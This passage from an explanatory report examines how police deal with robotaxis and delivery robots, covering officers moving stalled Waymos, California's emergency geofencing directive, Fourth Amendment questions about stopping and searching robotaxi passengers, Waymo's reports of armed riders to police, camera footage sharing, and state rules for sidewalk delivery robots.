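Police in other cities have also driven stopped Waymos away. SFist (2025) reports that San Francisco police quickly unlocked and drove away Waymos that had stalled during Mayor Lurie's inauguration party in Chinatown in January 2025. *Texas Deputy Moves Waymo Taxi Blocking Fire Crews* reports that at the Dallas gas explosion in 2026, the deputy constable contacted Waymo support and drove the car away after the company had unlocked it remotely.

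The clearest timing comes from the mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026, where a Waymo blocked an ambulance. The Texas Tribune reports that an officer drove the car into a parking garage within a minute and a half of arriving. The ambulance driver still had to look for another route. An officer can clear the way for later vehicles, but can help the first blocked vehicle only if already there.

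These cases probably make the method look more reliable than it is, because they come from videos and news reports in which the officer succeeded. In every case, the car also had a steering wheel and a working connection to the company.

### Who is liable when an officer drives

Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, an officer who takes the wheel becomes the driver because the car is no longer in autonomous mode. For the same reason, the manufacturer cannot receive a notice of noncompliance if the officer runs a red light.

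Under California law, a public body is generally liable for injuries that an employee causes by driving negligently on duty. A separate rule protects officers from personal liability when they drive an authorised emergency vehicle to an emergency, but a borrowed robotaxi probably doesn't qualify as an authorised emergency vehicle. The city would normally pay whether or not the rule protects the officer. The car's owner may also be liable, up to a fixed sum, because a representative who authorises manual driving has given permission to use the car.

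Tennessee's rule is less clear on this point. The law firm Hughes & Coleman quotes a statute that applies product liability and ordinary negligence law to accidents involving a vehicle that the automated system is operating. The firm adds that the owner or lessee is liable. The automated system was no longer operating the car once the Nashville officer had taken over, so a court would probably have treated a crash like any other involving a police driver.

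Fault is hardest to judge when control passes from the software to the officer. If the car lurches forward as the system disengages, the officer may blame the software while the company says the officer touched the pedal. The car's data should settle the dispute, but the company holds that data. Police departments could reduce the risk by agreeing with each company in advance that it will preserve the data and cover damage from a careful, authorised move.

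### Cars without a steering wheel

Officers can't drive a Zoox robotaxi or a Tesla Cybercab because neither has a steering wheel. California requires remote staff to be able to let an emergency official move a car, but officials can only push or tow a car that has no manual controls.

According to CalMatters, from July 2028 the new law will also require companies that run such cars commercially to have remote staff who can put a car in neutral so that an official can move it, move it themselves as the official directs, or turn it off and keep it still. The digest leaves these controls with the company's staff, although SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the requirement as enabling "remote vehicle shutdown or movement by emergency officials", which could suggest that officials will have their own controls.

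The May version of the bill went further and would have required a manual override inside every commercial driverless car, so that emergency crews could put the car in neutral themselves. The Assembly Committee on Transportation warned that federal law might override some of the bill's provisions and noted that the design of such systems is usually a federal matter. Leaving the controls with remote staff may avoid that legal problem, but if the connection fails, nobody at the scene can release the wheels. A heavy car in neutral could also roll away from the people pushing it on one of San Francisco's steeper streets.

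### Crews as roadside help

If nobody at the scene can move the car, the officer has to wait for the company or a tow truck. Waymo sends roadside staff to retrieve a car when remote help fails. Axios (2026) describes an Atlanta police procedure under which a Waymo representative can send someone to pick up the car. A tow truck can move the car without the driving software, but a car in Park has locked wheels, so towing it may require a flatbed or wheel dollies.

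Companies have long said that moving a stopped car is not the job of emergency crews. In 2023 an industry representative told San Francisco officials that it was "never the responsibility of the first responder" and that the companies only wanted to offer it as an option, Mission Local (2023) reports. Cruise had made a video showing how to clear one of its cars from a road, which took three or four people.

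San Francisco officials later complained that the option had become routine. By the March 2026 hearing, they and Waymo agreed that the company relied too heavily on first responders to remove disabled cars, according to SFCTA. When Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked what Waymo was doing to free crews for other work, a company specialist pointed to the 1,000 first responders in the city who had taken its online training. That training makes crews faster at moving cars but does not reduce how often they have to move them. Futurism reports that Mahmood was not satisfied with the answer.

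Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs a Texas transport safety group, takes a more favourable view. After the Austin shooting, he told The Texas Tribune that four years earlier police had no system for getting into a driverless car and moving it. It is better for an officer to be able to move a car than to wait beside it. The complaint is stronger for ordinary stalls that a company could clear itself if it kept enough staff nearby.

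California's new law addresses that complaint by requiring companies, from July 2028, to send a local technician immediately when an emergency official or 911 centre asks for one. The DMV must set reasonable response times. The May version of the bill set limits of five minutes for a car that could still drive and 30 minutes for one that needed field staff or a tow. The Assembly Committee on Transportation called such deadlines unrealistic in city traffic.

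According to SFCTA, a company can also face a fine of up to $10,000 for each car that blocks an ambulance, fire engine or police vehicle for more than 30 minutes after officials have asked for a technician. This creates an odd incentive, because the company avoids that fine if firefighters can't wait and push the car aside after ten minutes. A charge for each car that public employees have to move would address the complaint more directly.

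### The emergency geofencing directive

Crews would have fewer cars to move if driverless cars stayed away from emergencies. Since 1 July 2026, California officials have been able to send a manufacturer an emergency geofencing directive, which identifies an area and requires the company to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.

Section 38751 of the Vehicle Code, which FindLaw reproduces, lets any dispatcher, peace officer or first responder issue one. From July 2028, traffic and parking enforcement staff can too. The official can identify the area by street address, intersection, coordinates or any other reasonable method, and must give an initial duration, which an official can later extend. The statute requires an emergency, defined as a sudden and unexpected occurrence that demands immediate action, so a marathon or a planned parade would not normally qualify.

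The statute lets an official send a directive by any of the "commonly available communication methods", which could include a phone call, an email or an automatic message from a dispatch system, instead of creating a special channel. An agency must first tell the company that it wants to use the tool, and the company then has 30 business days (about six weeks) to supply the necessary information. Assemblymember Phil Ting's office called the arrangement "opt-in". A fire department that has not signed up before a major fire can still phone the company and ask it to keep its cars away, but it may have no agreed way to send a directive.

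The agency also has to make arrangements with each company separately. The Assembly Committee on Transportation counted six companies that had received permits to test without a driver. In a city where several of them operate, a dispatcher would have to send the same directive to each company unless the dispatch software did it automatically.

Heavy trucks are not exempt. The statute excuses them from the rules on voice devices and overrides, but not from geofencing.

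Outside California, police may have to rely on a company's cooperation. For long road closures, Atlanta's procedure advises officers to either ask Waymo for a geofence or park a patrol car across the road. It warns that a Waymo may not recognise crime scene tape, Axios reports. Earlier that month, one had slowly rolled into a closed area near a crime scene on Cheshire Bridge Road. A parked patrol car is a sensible backup even with a geofence, because it also stops human drivers.

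### What has to happen within two minutes

California DMV's adopted regulation gives a manufacturer two minutes from receiving the message to "issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid the area, and the statute has the same time limit. Neither sets a deadline for the cars to be gone, although some reports say they must be out within two minutes.

The confusion probably comes from the California DMV's announcement. The department states the two-minute duty correctly in one place, but writes elsewhere that any car already inside the zone "must exit" and no more may enter. Someone who combines the two passages could easily conclude that the cars have two minutes to leave.

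The drafting history supports the narrower reading. An earlier draft defined the avoidance area as a place where driverless cars were prohibited from operating until the agency allowed them back. In a revised text, California DMV (2025) replaced that prohibition with a requirement that the manufacturer issue an instruction. A robotaxi still in the area ten minutes later would have broken the draft rule, but under the adopted text the company may have complied fully. The department has said, however, that cars that violate a restriction can put the company's permit at risk.

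This wording is defensible because a company cannot promise that a car will get through a traffic jam or past a parked fire engine. But firefighters need an empty street, and a company can meet its deadline while its cars are still there. The state could learn how well the directive works by requiring companies to report when the last car left each area.

### A building fire, minute by minute

Suppose a dispatcher learns of a fire in a San Francisco apartment block and closes the streets within a quarter of a mile. The dispatcher phones the driverless car company as the fire engines set off and directs it to keep its cars out of those streets.

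| Time | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The dispatcher calls the company | Start of the example |
| 0:30 | A member of the remote staff answers | Legal limit |
| 1:15 | The dispatcher has given the area and duration | Assumed 45 seconds |
| 3:15 | The company instructs its fleet | Legal limit |
| 4:45 | The last freely moving car leaves | Assumed quarter of a mile at 10 miles per hour |
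| No limit | A trapped or confused car leaves | Someone has to move it |

If the dispatch system sent the directive automatically at the start, the company would have to instruct its cars by 2:00, though it might need only seconds to do this if its own system were automatic. The last freely moving car would be out by about 3:30.

US fire departments commonly aim to get the first engine to a fire about 5 minutes and 20 seconds after the station receives the alarm. A directive sent at the start could therefore clear most cars just before the engine arrives. If the fire captain requests one only on arrival, most cars would not be cleared until about 10 minutes and 5 seconds after the alarm, and the crew would already have laid its hoses among them. The directive is most useful if dispatchers routinely send it for serious fires.

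Even then, moving some cars can make matters worse. A robotaxi parked safely at the kerb might pull out and meet the incoming fire engine on a narrow street, or the fastest way out may lead past the burning building. The company's software should choose a route away from the emergency, and staff should be able to leave a car where it is if moving it would be more dangerous.

Neither the statute nor the department's geofencing clause mentions passengers. A passenger already inside the area will presumably have to ride out of it, and one whose destination is there will have to get out at the edge. Being kept out is inconvenient for most people but serious for a parent trying to reach a child inside. It is also unclear whether a company should let a passenger out immediately on request, since stopping would delay the car's departure. Companies could reduce these problems by telling passengers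 why the route has changed and letting them out at the first safe place beyond the boundary.

It is unclear whether officials have used the directive since July 2026. The statute doesn't require agencies or companies to publish how many directives they send or receive. From 2028, the DMV must publish quarterly statistics based on companies' reports about emergencies and officials' requests. These may show how often officials use the directive and how quickly companies respond.

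### Letting police stop the cars themselves

A geofencing directive still goes through the company, but some people have considered letting police command the cars directly. *Automated Seizures* (2019), an essay by Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, examines how police might stop self-driving cars remotely.

The main advantage of a direct command would be speed. A car that is about to drive over a fire hose might reach it before anyone at the company picks up the phone. A direct command would also work when the company's support line is overloaded, and it could end a pursuit without patrol cars having to box the vehicle in. California already has a limited version of this. If a driverless car has an override system, section 38751 requires the company to give police and firefighters access to it in an emergency so that they can immobilise or move the car,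 but they have to be at the car to use it.

A stop by remote command would still be a seizure under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, so the police would need a lawful reason. The Supreme Court held in *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979) that officers may not stop drivers at random to check their papers. But in *Whren v. United States* (1996) it allowed officers who have seen a traffic violation to stop the car whatever their real motive. Officers now make fewer such stops than they could, partly because each one takes time and effort. If an officer could stop a car by tapping a screen, that limit would largely disappear, along with much of the protection it gives against unjustified stops.

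Goodall, a researcher at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, applies a similar argument to whole cities. During the search for the Boston Marathon bomber in 2013, officials asked residents to stay indoors. The shutdown cost an estimated $240 million to $333 million a day and involved 19,000 National Guard troops. Goodall argues that such costs discourage governments from locking down large areas, but that driverless cars could make lockdowns much cheaper.

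The paper describes three ways to keep driverless cars out of an area besides asking the developers. A government could jam the wireless signals the cars use, although US law forbids state and local authorities from doing so. It could mark roads as closed on digital maps, perhaps with a virtual fence that a car will not cross even if its sensors show a clear road. Or it could put out cones and police tape and rely on the cars to stay outside them. Waymo's record in closed freeway lanes suggests that cones and tape would not yet be dependable.

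If a lockdown stopped cars that had no manual controls, their passengers would need remote drivers. Goodall uses a formula from call-centre planning, known as Erlang C, to show why there would not be enough. The workload *A* is the number of requests per hour divided by the number that one operator can handle per hour. With *N* operators, the probability that a caller has to wait is:

*P* = *W* / (1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*^(*N*−1)/(*N*−1)! + *W*), where *W* = (*A*^*N*/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *A*)

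For example, ten operators who each need five minutes per request can handle 120 requests an hour. At 96 requests an hour, *A* is 8 and about 41 per cent of callers wait. At 120, *A* equals *N*, so the formula no longer applies and the queue keeps growing.

Goodall estimates that if every car in the United States drove itself, 19,072 operators working in shifts could handle normal requests for help. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment. If all of them needed help at once, there would be nearly eight cars for every operator in the country. Many of those operators would be off shift, so each one on duty would have even more cars to help.

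Most people in 2026 can drive their own cars, so this scenario is still some way off. It is a more immediate problem for people who depend on robotaxis because they cannot drive, and for any passenger whose car stops near a wildfire or an attacker.

Hacking is a more immediate concern. A single command channel for every make of car would be a valuable target, because a hacker with one stolen password might be able to stop thousands of vehicles. Geofencing carries a similar but smaller risk, since a false directive that sends cars out of an area would usually do less harm than a false command that stops them in traffic. The statute does not specify how a company should check that a directive is genuine, and two minutes leaves little time to do it by hand. Agencies and companies could use the six-week set-up period to exchange secure credentials.

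These objections apply most strongly to a power to halt many cars at once. A command that worked only on one nearby car, identified the officer and left a record would give police most of the benefit with much less risk. It would help mainly with cars that keep moving when they should stop, but emergency crews complain more often about cars that have already stopped.

For larger areas, Goodall recommends restricting as few people as possible for as short a time as possible, with independent oversight, an automatic end date and exceptions for medical trips. Elected leaders should also take part in decisions that affect a whole city. California's directive has an initial duration, but section 38751 sets no maximum area or limit on extensions, makes no exception for medical trips and does not require a supervisor's approval. These omissions are reasonable for one burning building, where delay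 is the greater danger. The state should require a senior official to approve any directive that covers a whole district or lasts for days, and to publish the reason for it.

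## Passengers, cameras and searches

When police stop a robotaxi with a passenger in it, she is the only person they can question, although she was not driving. In *Brendlin v. California* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a traffic stop seizes the passengers as well as the driver, because a reasonable passenger would not feel free to walk away. Passengers can therefore challenge the stop under the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches and seizures, and ask a court to exclude evidence that police found because of it. No reported decision appears to apply *Brendlin* to a car without a driver, but the Court's reasoning would apply equally there.

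### What an officer may ask of a passenger

A robotaxi that runs a red light almost certainly gives an officer a lawful reason to stop it, even if nobody in the car has broken the law. Police also stop cars for faults such as a broken brake light, whoever is to blame. It is less clear how long the stop can last. In *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court limited a traffic stop to the time police need to deal with the violation and make related checks, such as looking at the driver's licence and insurance. A robotaxi has no driver to check, so there is little left to do once the officer has spoken to the remote staff and filled in a notice of noncompliance. After that, police need separate grounds to hold the passenger any longer.

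Until then the officer can ask her what happened. She may be a useful witness, but she does not have to answer. Officers can also order passengers out of a lawfully stopped car for safety. The car's mistake alone does not justify most other steps.

| What the officer does | What the officer needs | Main case |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a passenger out | A lawful stop | *Maryland v. Wilson* (1997) |
| Demands her identification | Reasonable suspicion about her, at least in the western states under the Ninth Circuit appeals court | *United States v. Landeros* (2019) |
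| Pats her down | Reasonable suspicion that she is armed and dangerous | *Arizona v. Johnson* (2009) |
| Searches the car | Probable cause to believe it holds contraband or evidence of a crime | *Carroll v. United States* (1925) |
| Searches her bag in the car | The same, if the bag could hold what police are looking for | *Wyoming v. Houghton* (1999) |

Reasonable suspicion requires specific facts that point to a crime, and probable cause, a higher standard, requires a fair probability of one. A software error does not meet either standard against the passenger. If a human driver weaves across a lane, an officer may suspect that she is drunk and look for further signs. The same weaving by a robotaxi suggests a fault in its driving system, so the officer needs another reason to suspect the passenger, such as a gun on the seat or a report from the company.

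If police search a robotaxi, it is unclear whether the passenger can challenge the search. In *Rakas v. Illinois* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to let passengers challenge a search of someone else's car in which they claimed no interest. But in *Byrd v. United States* (2018), it held that a driver in lawful possession of a rental car can generally challenge a search of it, even if the rental agreement doesn't list him. Unlike Rakas, a robotaxi rider has paid to have the cabin to herself for the trip, but she doesn't control the car as Byrd did. The Court has also listed taxis among the places where the Fourth Amendment protects people. Nobody appears to have tested the question for robotaxis. Waymo could complicate it by consenting to a search of its car, though that consent probably wouldn't cover a rider's closed bag.

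### Drunk passengers

California makes it a crime for a person under the influence of alcohol "to drive a vehicle". In *Mercer v. Department of Motor Vehicles* (1991), the state's Supreme Court held that driving requires deliberately moving the vehicle. Police had found Mercer slumped over the wheel of a parked car with its engine running, which was not enough to establish driving. A robotaxi passenger who only enters a destination seems even further from driving, and the DMV's definition of a passenger supports this.

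Arizona's law is broader, because it also covers anyone in "actual physical control" of a vehicle. Arizona courts ask whether the person's control posed a real danger. A passenger asleep in the back of a Waymo has no such control, but one who climbs into the driver's seat would give a prosecutor a stronger argument. No reported decision in either state appears to involve a drunk-driving charge against a robotaxi passenger. The owner of a level 3 car has a much weaker defense, since she must be fit to take over driving.

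In March 2024, after a Waymo dropped off its passenger in Los Angeles, a man got into the driver's seat and tried to put the car into Drive, but the controls did not respond. According to LAPD's *Suspect Arrested in Attempt Vehicle Theft of Fully Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service Vehicle* (2024), a Waymo representative told him over the car's communication system to get out and called the police when he stayed. Officers arrested him for attempted theft. Under *Mercer*, a drunk person who did the same would probably not count as driving, though a prosecutor might charge him with attempted drunk driving.

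Other alcohol laws still apply to passengers. California generally forbids drinking in a vehicle on the road. There is an exception for passengers in licensed taxis, buses and limousines, but it does not mention robotaxis. The state also bars passengers under 21 from possessing alcohol in a car in most circumstances.

### San Mateo, July 2026

On the afternoon of 6 July 2026, a Waymo representative called the police in San Mateo, south of San Francisco, to report that two riders appeared drunk and were firing what looked like a black gun out of the window. In KTVU's *Teens detained in San Mateo after drinking alcohol, shooting toy guns* (2026), police spokesperson Jeanine Luna says the representative was watching through the interior camera. The representative reported seeing the apparent gun recoil, and seeing the riders pass it back and forth and hide it from people on the street.

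The company then had the car pull into a shopping centre car park near El Camino Real and 20th Avenue. Police told KTVU that the Waymo operator had told the riders the car was having problems and was disabled. About six officers surrounded the car, and police video shows several approaching with guns drawn, according to 404 Media's *Cops Say Waymo Snitched on Teens for Allegedly Drinking*. They ordered the riders out, searched the car and found an open container of alcohol and a toy that fires water beads, which someone appeared to have painted over.

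The riders were two 15-year-old boys. Some headlines and articles said they had been arrested, but Luna said police had released them to their parents without arresting them (Neuman, 2026, *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns*). Any charges would depend on the video from inside the car, which police had requested.

Several reports credited the car with the decision to stop and alert police. Los Cerritos Community News' *Robotaxi Becomes Robocop* (2026) opens by saying that the Waymo "stopped itself, alerted police and waited for officers", but two paragraphs later says an employee watching the cameras raised the alarm. Carscoops' *A Waymo Turned Robocop On Two Teens Drinking And Firing Toy Guns* has a similar headline, but its text says it is unclear how Waymo learned of the behaviour. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo calls San Mateo police on teens for drinking, shooting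 toy guns* (2026) reports instead that the police stopped the car.

In Luna's account, which is the most detailed, someone at Waymo watched the riders, concluded that the object was probably a gun and phoned the police. The company also chose where the car would stop, and Ding (2026), in *Police detain 2 teens after a joy ride in a Waymo*, reports that it told officers it was pulling the car over. Why the employee looked at the camera is unknown. According to Neuman, police said that Waymo's "systems" had detected the behaviour, which could mean software. But a bystander who photographed the boys hanging out of the windows could also have called the company. Waymo did not answer Ding's questions about this.

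The police had good legal grounds for the stop. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the Supreme Court held that an anonymous tip about a young man with a gun did not justify searching him. Waymo's representative was identifiable and was describing events they had just watched, which makes the report much more reliable. The report was still wrong about the gun, and armed officers confronted two children as a result. Luna told Neuman that officers had treated it as a high-risk stop to keep everyone safe.

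She also stressed that the boys were not locked in and could have left before the police arrived. That matters legally, because the Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not a company acting on its own. Telling the riders that the car had broken down was probably safer than telling someone suspected of having a gun that police were coming. But if companies do this often, riders may stop believing such messages when a car really has a fault and they need to get out.

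### San Francisco, September 2026

Shortly before 4 a.m. on Thursday 3 September, San Francisco police made another high-risk stop of a Waymo, on 40th Avenue in the Outer Richmond. (*Pair of Juveniles Arrested After Waymo Reports 'AR-Style' Ghost Gun to SFPD* (Ruskin, 2026) gives this date; another account gives 4 September.) Waymo had alerted the emergency services to a rifle in the car. This time officers found a real weapon, an untraceable homemade "ghost gun" in the style of an AR-15 rifle, as well as suspected marijuana and mace spray. They arrested the two riders, a boy and a girl, and booked them into a juvenile detention centre on charges related to illegal gun possession.

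Tom's Hardware's *Waymo robotaxi calls cops on riders handling loaded AR-style ghost gun* says the car's cameras recognised the weapon. The article's only further explanation is its understanding that sensors flag some behaviour and people then review the footage. A Waymo spokesperson referred only to a "violation of our terms of service involving a firearm" and did not explain who or what had noticed it, according to *Waymo Calls Cops on Passengers With Assault Rifle* (Landymore, 2026). Landymore writes that Waymo pulled the car over before alerting the emergency services.

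The company therefore made the decision in both cases, but there is direct evidence only in the San Mateo case that a member of staff judged what the camera showed. If software now flags weapons for staff to review, its error rate matters, because police treat a reported gun as real until they know otherwise. These two cases, one involving a toy and the other a rifle, are too few to estimate that rate.

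### What the cameras record

Waymo's cars carry up to 29 cameras that give an all-round view in daylight and low light, according to the company's website, cited by Neuman. The cabin has separate cameras and microphones. Waymo's support page says staff use the interior cameras to check that cars are clean, find lost property and help in emergencies. It also says the company does not use facial recognition to identify people. Staff may review video after someone raises a problem, and "in more urgent circumstances, Support may access live video during a trip".

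Police knew the outside cameras were useful long before the San Mateo stop. A San Francisco police training document that Vice published in 2022 described driverless cars as a source of investigative leads and noted that investigators had already used their recordings several times. A detective typically spots a Waymo in a shop's security video and then asks Waymo for the car's footage. In 2025 a Waymo clearly recorded a hit-and-run in Los Angeles, and the police published the footage, which had helped their investigation.

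Waymo said at the time that it gives police data only in response to a valid legal request, usually a warrant, subpoena or court order, and that it narrows requests that are too broad. A judge issues a warrant only on probable cause, but a subpoena often requires only that the material be relevant to an investigation. Waymo's published policy also allows it to share data to "protect the safety of you and others", which would cover a call like the one in San Mateo, where no judge was involved.

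The law does not clearly require more. California's Electronic Communications Privacy Act requires a warrant for much digital information, but its rule on data from devices appears not to require one when police ask the company that lawfully holds the device. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of a phone's location records but did not restrict the use of ordinary security cameras. Video of one crash from one car resembles security camera footage, while tracing one person through a month of recordings from a thousand cars would be much more like the tracking in *Carpenter*. A rider's trip history falls somewhere between the two, and in 2022 the Ninth Circuit rejected a privacy claim over similar records from rental scooters.

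Outsiders can't tell how many requests for footage Waymo receives, because Google's transparency report counts them only within a total of nearly 290,000 government requests worldwide in the first half of 2025. Google disclosed some information in more than 80 per cent of those cases. Most requests presumably concerned email and other accounts, so neither number is a useful guide to robotaxi footage. In 2023 Bloomberg found at least nine search warrants for Waymo's footage in San Francisco and Arizona's Maricopa County, when the fleet was much smaller than it is now.

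### Objections and replies

Critics of the Los Angeles case argued that police were using the company's cars as a mobile surveillance system. During protests there in 2025 against immigration raids, demonstrators vandalised Waymos, apparently angry that police could use the recordings, though Neuman found no evidence that police had done so. The worry is reasonable even without such evidence, because a fleet of robotaxis passes thousands of doorways every day, including those of clinics and places of worship, while a shop camera covers only one, and passers-by never agreed to the company's terms.

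Riders have agreed to be recorded, at least formally. Alessandro Acquisti, who studies information technology at the MIT Sloan School of Management, doubts that they know how the company will use the recordings. He accepts that carriers can have a duty to report or protect, but warns against using that duty as a pretext for collecting identifiable data indiscriminately. Irina Raicu, an internet ethicist at Santa Clara University, thinks people assume that a car with nobody else in it is private. The San Mateo police post, which began "Parents do you know where your teens are?", drew more than 150 comments, some from people who objected to the company delivering its riders to the police.

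Luna called the detention "wholly appropriate" because the police had received a report of a gun being fired from a moving vehicle. The security expert Bruce Schneier compares Waymo's cameras to a taxi driver's glances in the mirror, and notes that many Uber drivers record the back seat. The comparison supports the decision to call the police, since most taxi drivers would do the same if they saw a passenger fire what looked like a gun. It fits the recordings less well, because a driver's presence reminds passengers that someone can see them, and police cannot go back months later and replay what the driver saw. A light or spoken message when staff open the live video would give riders a similar reminder, and staff could leave it off when they suspect a weapon.

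Deleting video sooner would limit police access, but it would also lose evidence. In a case reported in June 2026, a thief took activewear from a San Francisco yoga studio and left in a Waymo. By the time police contacted the company, it had deleted all its footage of him, according to Carscoops. If the company published how long it keeps video, riders would know how long it could hand over footage of them, and detectives would know how quickly they had to request it.

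## Delivery robots and security patrol robots

Delivery robots carry meals and groceries along the pavement, and security robots patrol car parks, parks and stations with their cameras running. An officer can usually stop either kind by standing in front of it, though doing this with a robotaxi would be dangerous. Redirecting the robot is harder because the person who can do it is usually not at the scene, and few laws require the company to answer the phone.

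### How a delivery robot finds its way

A typical delivery robot is a lidded box on four or six wheels. Its cameras, often combined with lidar or ultrasonic sensors, detect people, kerbs and street furniture. Between tall buildings, satellite positioning can be wrong by several metres, which could put the robot in a traffic lane. The software therefore also compares what the sensors detect with a stored map to work out where the robot is. It then plans a path and stops the robot if something is in the way.

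Serve Robotics, which delivers for Uber Eats in Los Angeles and other cities, describes its robots as "autonomous, remotely supervised", according to 404 Media's *Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD*. A TechCrunch article in the AI Incident Database puts them at level 4 automation, the same as a robotaxi. But a human supervisor can take control when something blocks the pavement, and 404 Media writes that remote operators still often drive delivery robots.

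These workers may therefore be remote drivers, whereas Waymo's remote assistants only advise the car. Remote driving is more practical at low speed. During a half-second video delay, a robot moving at 3 miles per hour travels about two feet, and a car at 25 miles per hour travels about 18 feet. An officer who reached the worker could ask them to back the robot up three feet, and it would probably move at once.

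### Robots with the rights of pedestrians

Many US states treat a delivery robot as a kind of pedestrian. The Code of Virginia's *Personal delivery devices* gives a robot on a pavement or crossing "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian under the same circumstance". According to OTMA, a Pittsburgh transport association, Pennsylvania classes the robots as pedestrians under a 2020 act. *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*, from the state's transport department (PennDOT), sets out the main limits.

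| | Virginia | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed on the pavement | 10 miles per hour | 12 miles per hour |
| Greatest weight without cargo | 500 pounds | 550 pounds |
| Markings | Device number and the operator's identity | Company name, device number and telephone number |
| Giving way | As a pedestrian would, without blocking public rights of way | To all pedestrians and cyclists in pedestrian areas |
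| Human supervision | Not mentioned in the section on robots | An operator within 30 feet at first, then remote monitoring |
| Fine for breaking the robot rules | Not mentioned in the section on robots | $25 to $1,000, paid by the company |

These robots can be heavy. Pittsburgh City Paper called Pennsylvania's law arguably one of the least restrictive outside Florida, and noted that Washington state's weight limit was 120 pounds. A bill introduced in the Kentucky Legislature (2026) proposed a limit of 500 pounds and would have required the company to have a person able to monitor the robot and take control.

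Pedestrians have no general duty to give way to each other, so a robot with the same rights as a pedestrian would have as much claim to a narrow pavement as a wheelchair user. Pennsylvania avoids this by requiring the robot to yield. Virginia has no such rule and relies on its ban on blocking public rights of way, which may not settle who gives way when a robot and a pedestrian meet head-on.

The markings Virginia requires on delivery robots have become less useful to the police. The Code of Virginia's *Electric personal delivery devices* (2017) required a plate with the owner's name and contact information. The current text requires only a device number and a visible means of identifying the operator, so an officer can tell who operates a robot but may not find contact information on it.

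Pennsylvania holds companies responsible when their robots break the rules. *Criminal penalties* (2023), in the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes, makes it a summary offence, the state's lowest grade of crime, for an authorised company to violate the robot law. A court can fine the company if its robot fails to give way to a pedestrian, whereas a robotaxi company in California pays no fine when its car runs a red light.

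Virginia's section on robots makes anyone who uses one to commit a crime liable for that crime, but it does not specify who gets the ticket when a robot crosses against a signal, though the operator is the obvious candidate. Virginia also treats robots as pedestrians, and since 2021 it has barred officers from stopping pedestrians merely for crossing a road in the wrong place. Read literally, that rule covers robots too, but a court would probably reject this reading because the legislators wanted to reduce unnecessary police stops of people.

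A city permit scheme, by contrast, keeps robots out until the city approves them. San Francisco adopted one in December 2017. It allowed only testing, with at most three robots per company and nine in the whole city, at up to 3 miles per hour. The robots had to stay in certain industrial districts, with a human operator within 30 feet. These limits made a commercial service impossible, but they meant that an officer who encountered a robot would find someone responsible for it nearby.

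State laws can limit or remove cities' power to ban delivery robots. Under the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Local regulation* (2020), a municipality may ban the robots from a road or pedestrian area only if it consults the company operating them and finds that they would be a hazard there. Virginia authorises robots on pavements in every county, city and town. Local governments there can add safety rules for robots on their roads but cannot ban them.

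### Whether an officer can order a robot to stop

None of these laws gives officers a way to command the robot directly. Virginia requires the robot to obey traffic signals and signs and to have brakes that can bring it to a controlled stop, but only its software or a remote worker can apply the brakes. Like a pedestrian, the robot presumably must also obey an officer directing traffic, but nothing requires it to be able to recognise the officer's signal.

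In Pennsylvania, a company's application must describe "how a police officer or other emergency responder may stop or disable" its robots, according to the text reproduced by FindLaw. The company can choose the method, which might be a button, a phone call or something else. The Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Equipment* (2020) requires each robot to carry any software or equipment that the method needs.

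The officer also has to know what the method is. The September 2020 version of the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 1199* (2020) exempted the description of the method from public records requests, but not the robots' planned locations and identification numbers. Secrecy keeps the method from pranksters and thieves, but it makes officers depend on the state or the company for it. This was still manageable in October 2025, when PennDOT listed only four authorised companies.

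In Pennsylvania, the first phase of operation normally lasts up to 180 days. During this phase, the company's operator must be within 30 feet of the robot and able to see it, so an officer can simply speak to that person. In the second phase, the operator monitors the robot remotely and must be able to override it. PennDOT listed two companies, Avride and Tiny Mile, as having reached the second phase, both in Philadelphia.

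After that, the most reliable method is to stand in the robot's way. Because the robot has a duty to yield to pedestrians, anyone on the pavement can stop it this way. However, this doesn't keep the robot in place once the officer steps aside, or let the officer send it back the way it came.

### The police tape in Hollywood, September 2022

On 13 September 2022, Los Angeles police closed off the area around Hollywood High School after a report of a shooting, which turned out to be a hoax. At about 10 a.m. a Serve delivery robot reached the police tape. William Gude, who runs an account that monitors the police, filmed the robot pausing on the corner until someone lifted the tape, according to the TechCrunch article in the AI Incident Database. The robot then drove through the scene. Officers mostly ignored it, Futurism reports.

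A remote operator decided to take the robot past the police tape, though Vice joked that the robot had made the decision itself. Serve told Vice that its standard procedure was to find another route rather than cross barrier tape, and told Gizmodo that the incident was "the result of human error in navigating a blockage".

The robot's pause at the tape in Hollywood was therefore the right response, and the human operator overrode it. The operator could see the tape but may not have known why it was there, and could easily have mistaken somebody lifting it for permission to proceed. A remote assistant made a similar mistake in Austin in 2026, when a Waymo wrongly passed a school bus. Human supervision is a weak safeguard at a police cordon unless the supervisor has a firm rule to stop and find out who is in charge.

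The robot's crossing did no harm, and any officer could have blocked it. But if there had been a gunman, someone might have had to leave cover to block it.

### Obstructions in 2025 and 2026

The more recent incidents mostly involve pavements. On 31 August 2026, a woman running in Chicago filmed several Coco delivery robots clustered in her path. Coco apologised and blamed a deployment error that made the robots reroute simultaneously as they left their station, according to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). Several robots had the same problem in the same place at once, as Waymo's cars did on a much larger scale during the San Francisco blackout.

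Serve's delivery robots arrived in Chicago in September 2025. 404 Media reports that one later drove into a bus shelter and shattered the glass. The robots had already met organised opposition in the city, including a petition with thousands of signatures. McClure (2026) complains in *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think* that delivery robots too often fail to understand the rules of the road or the pavement.

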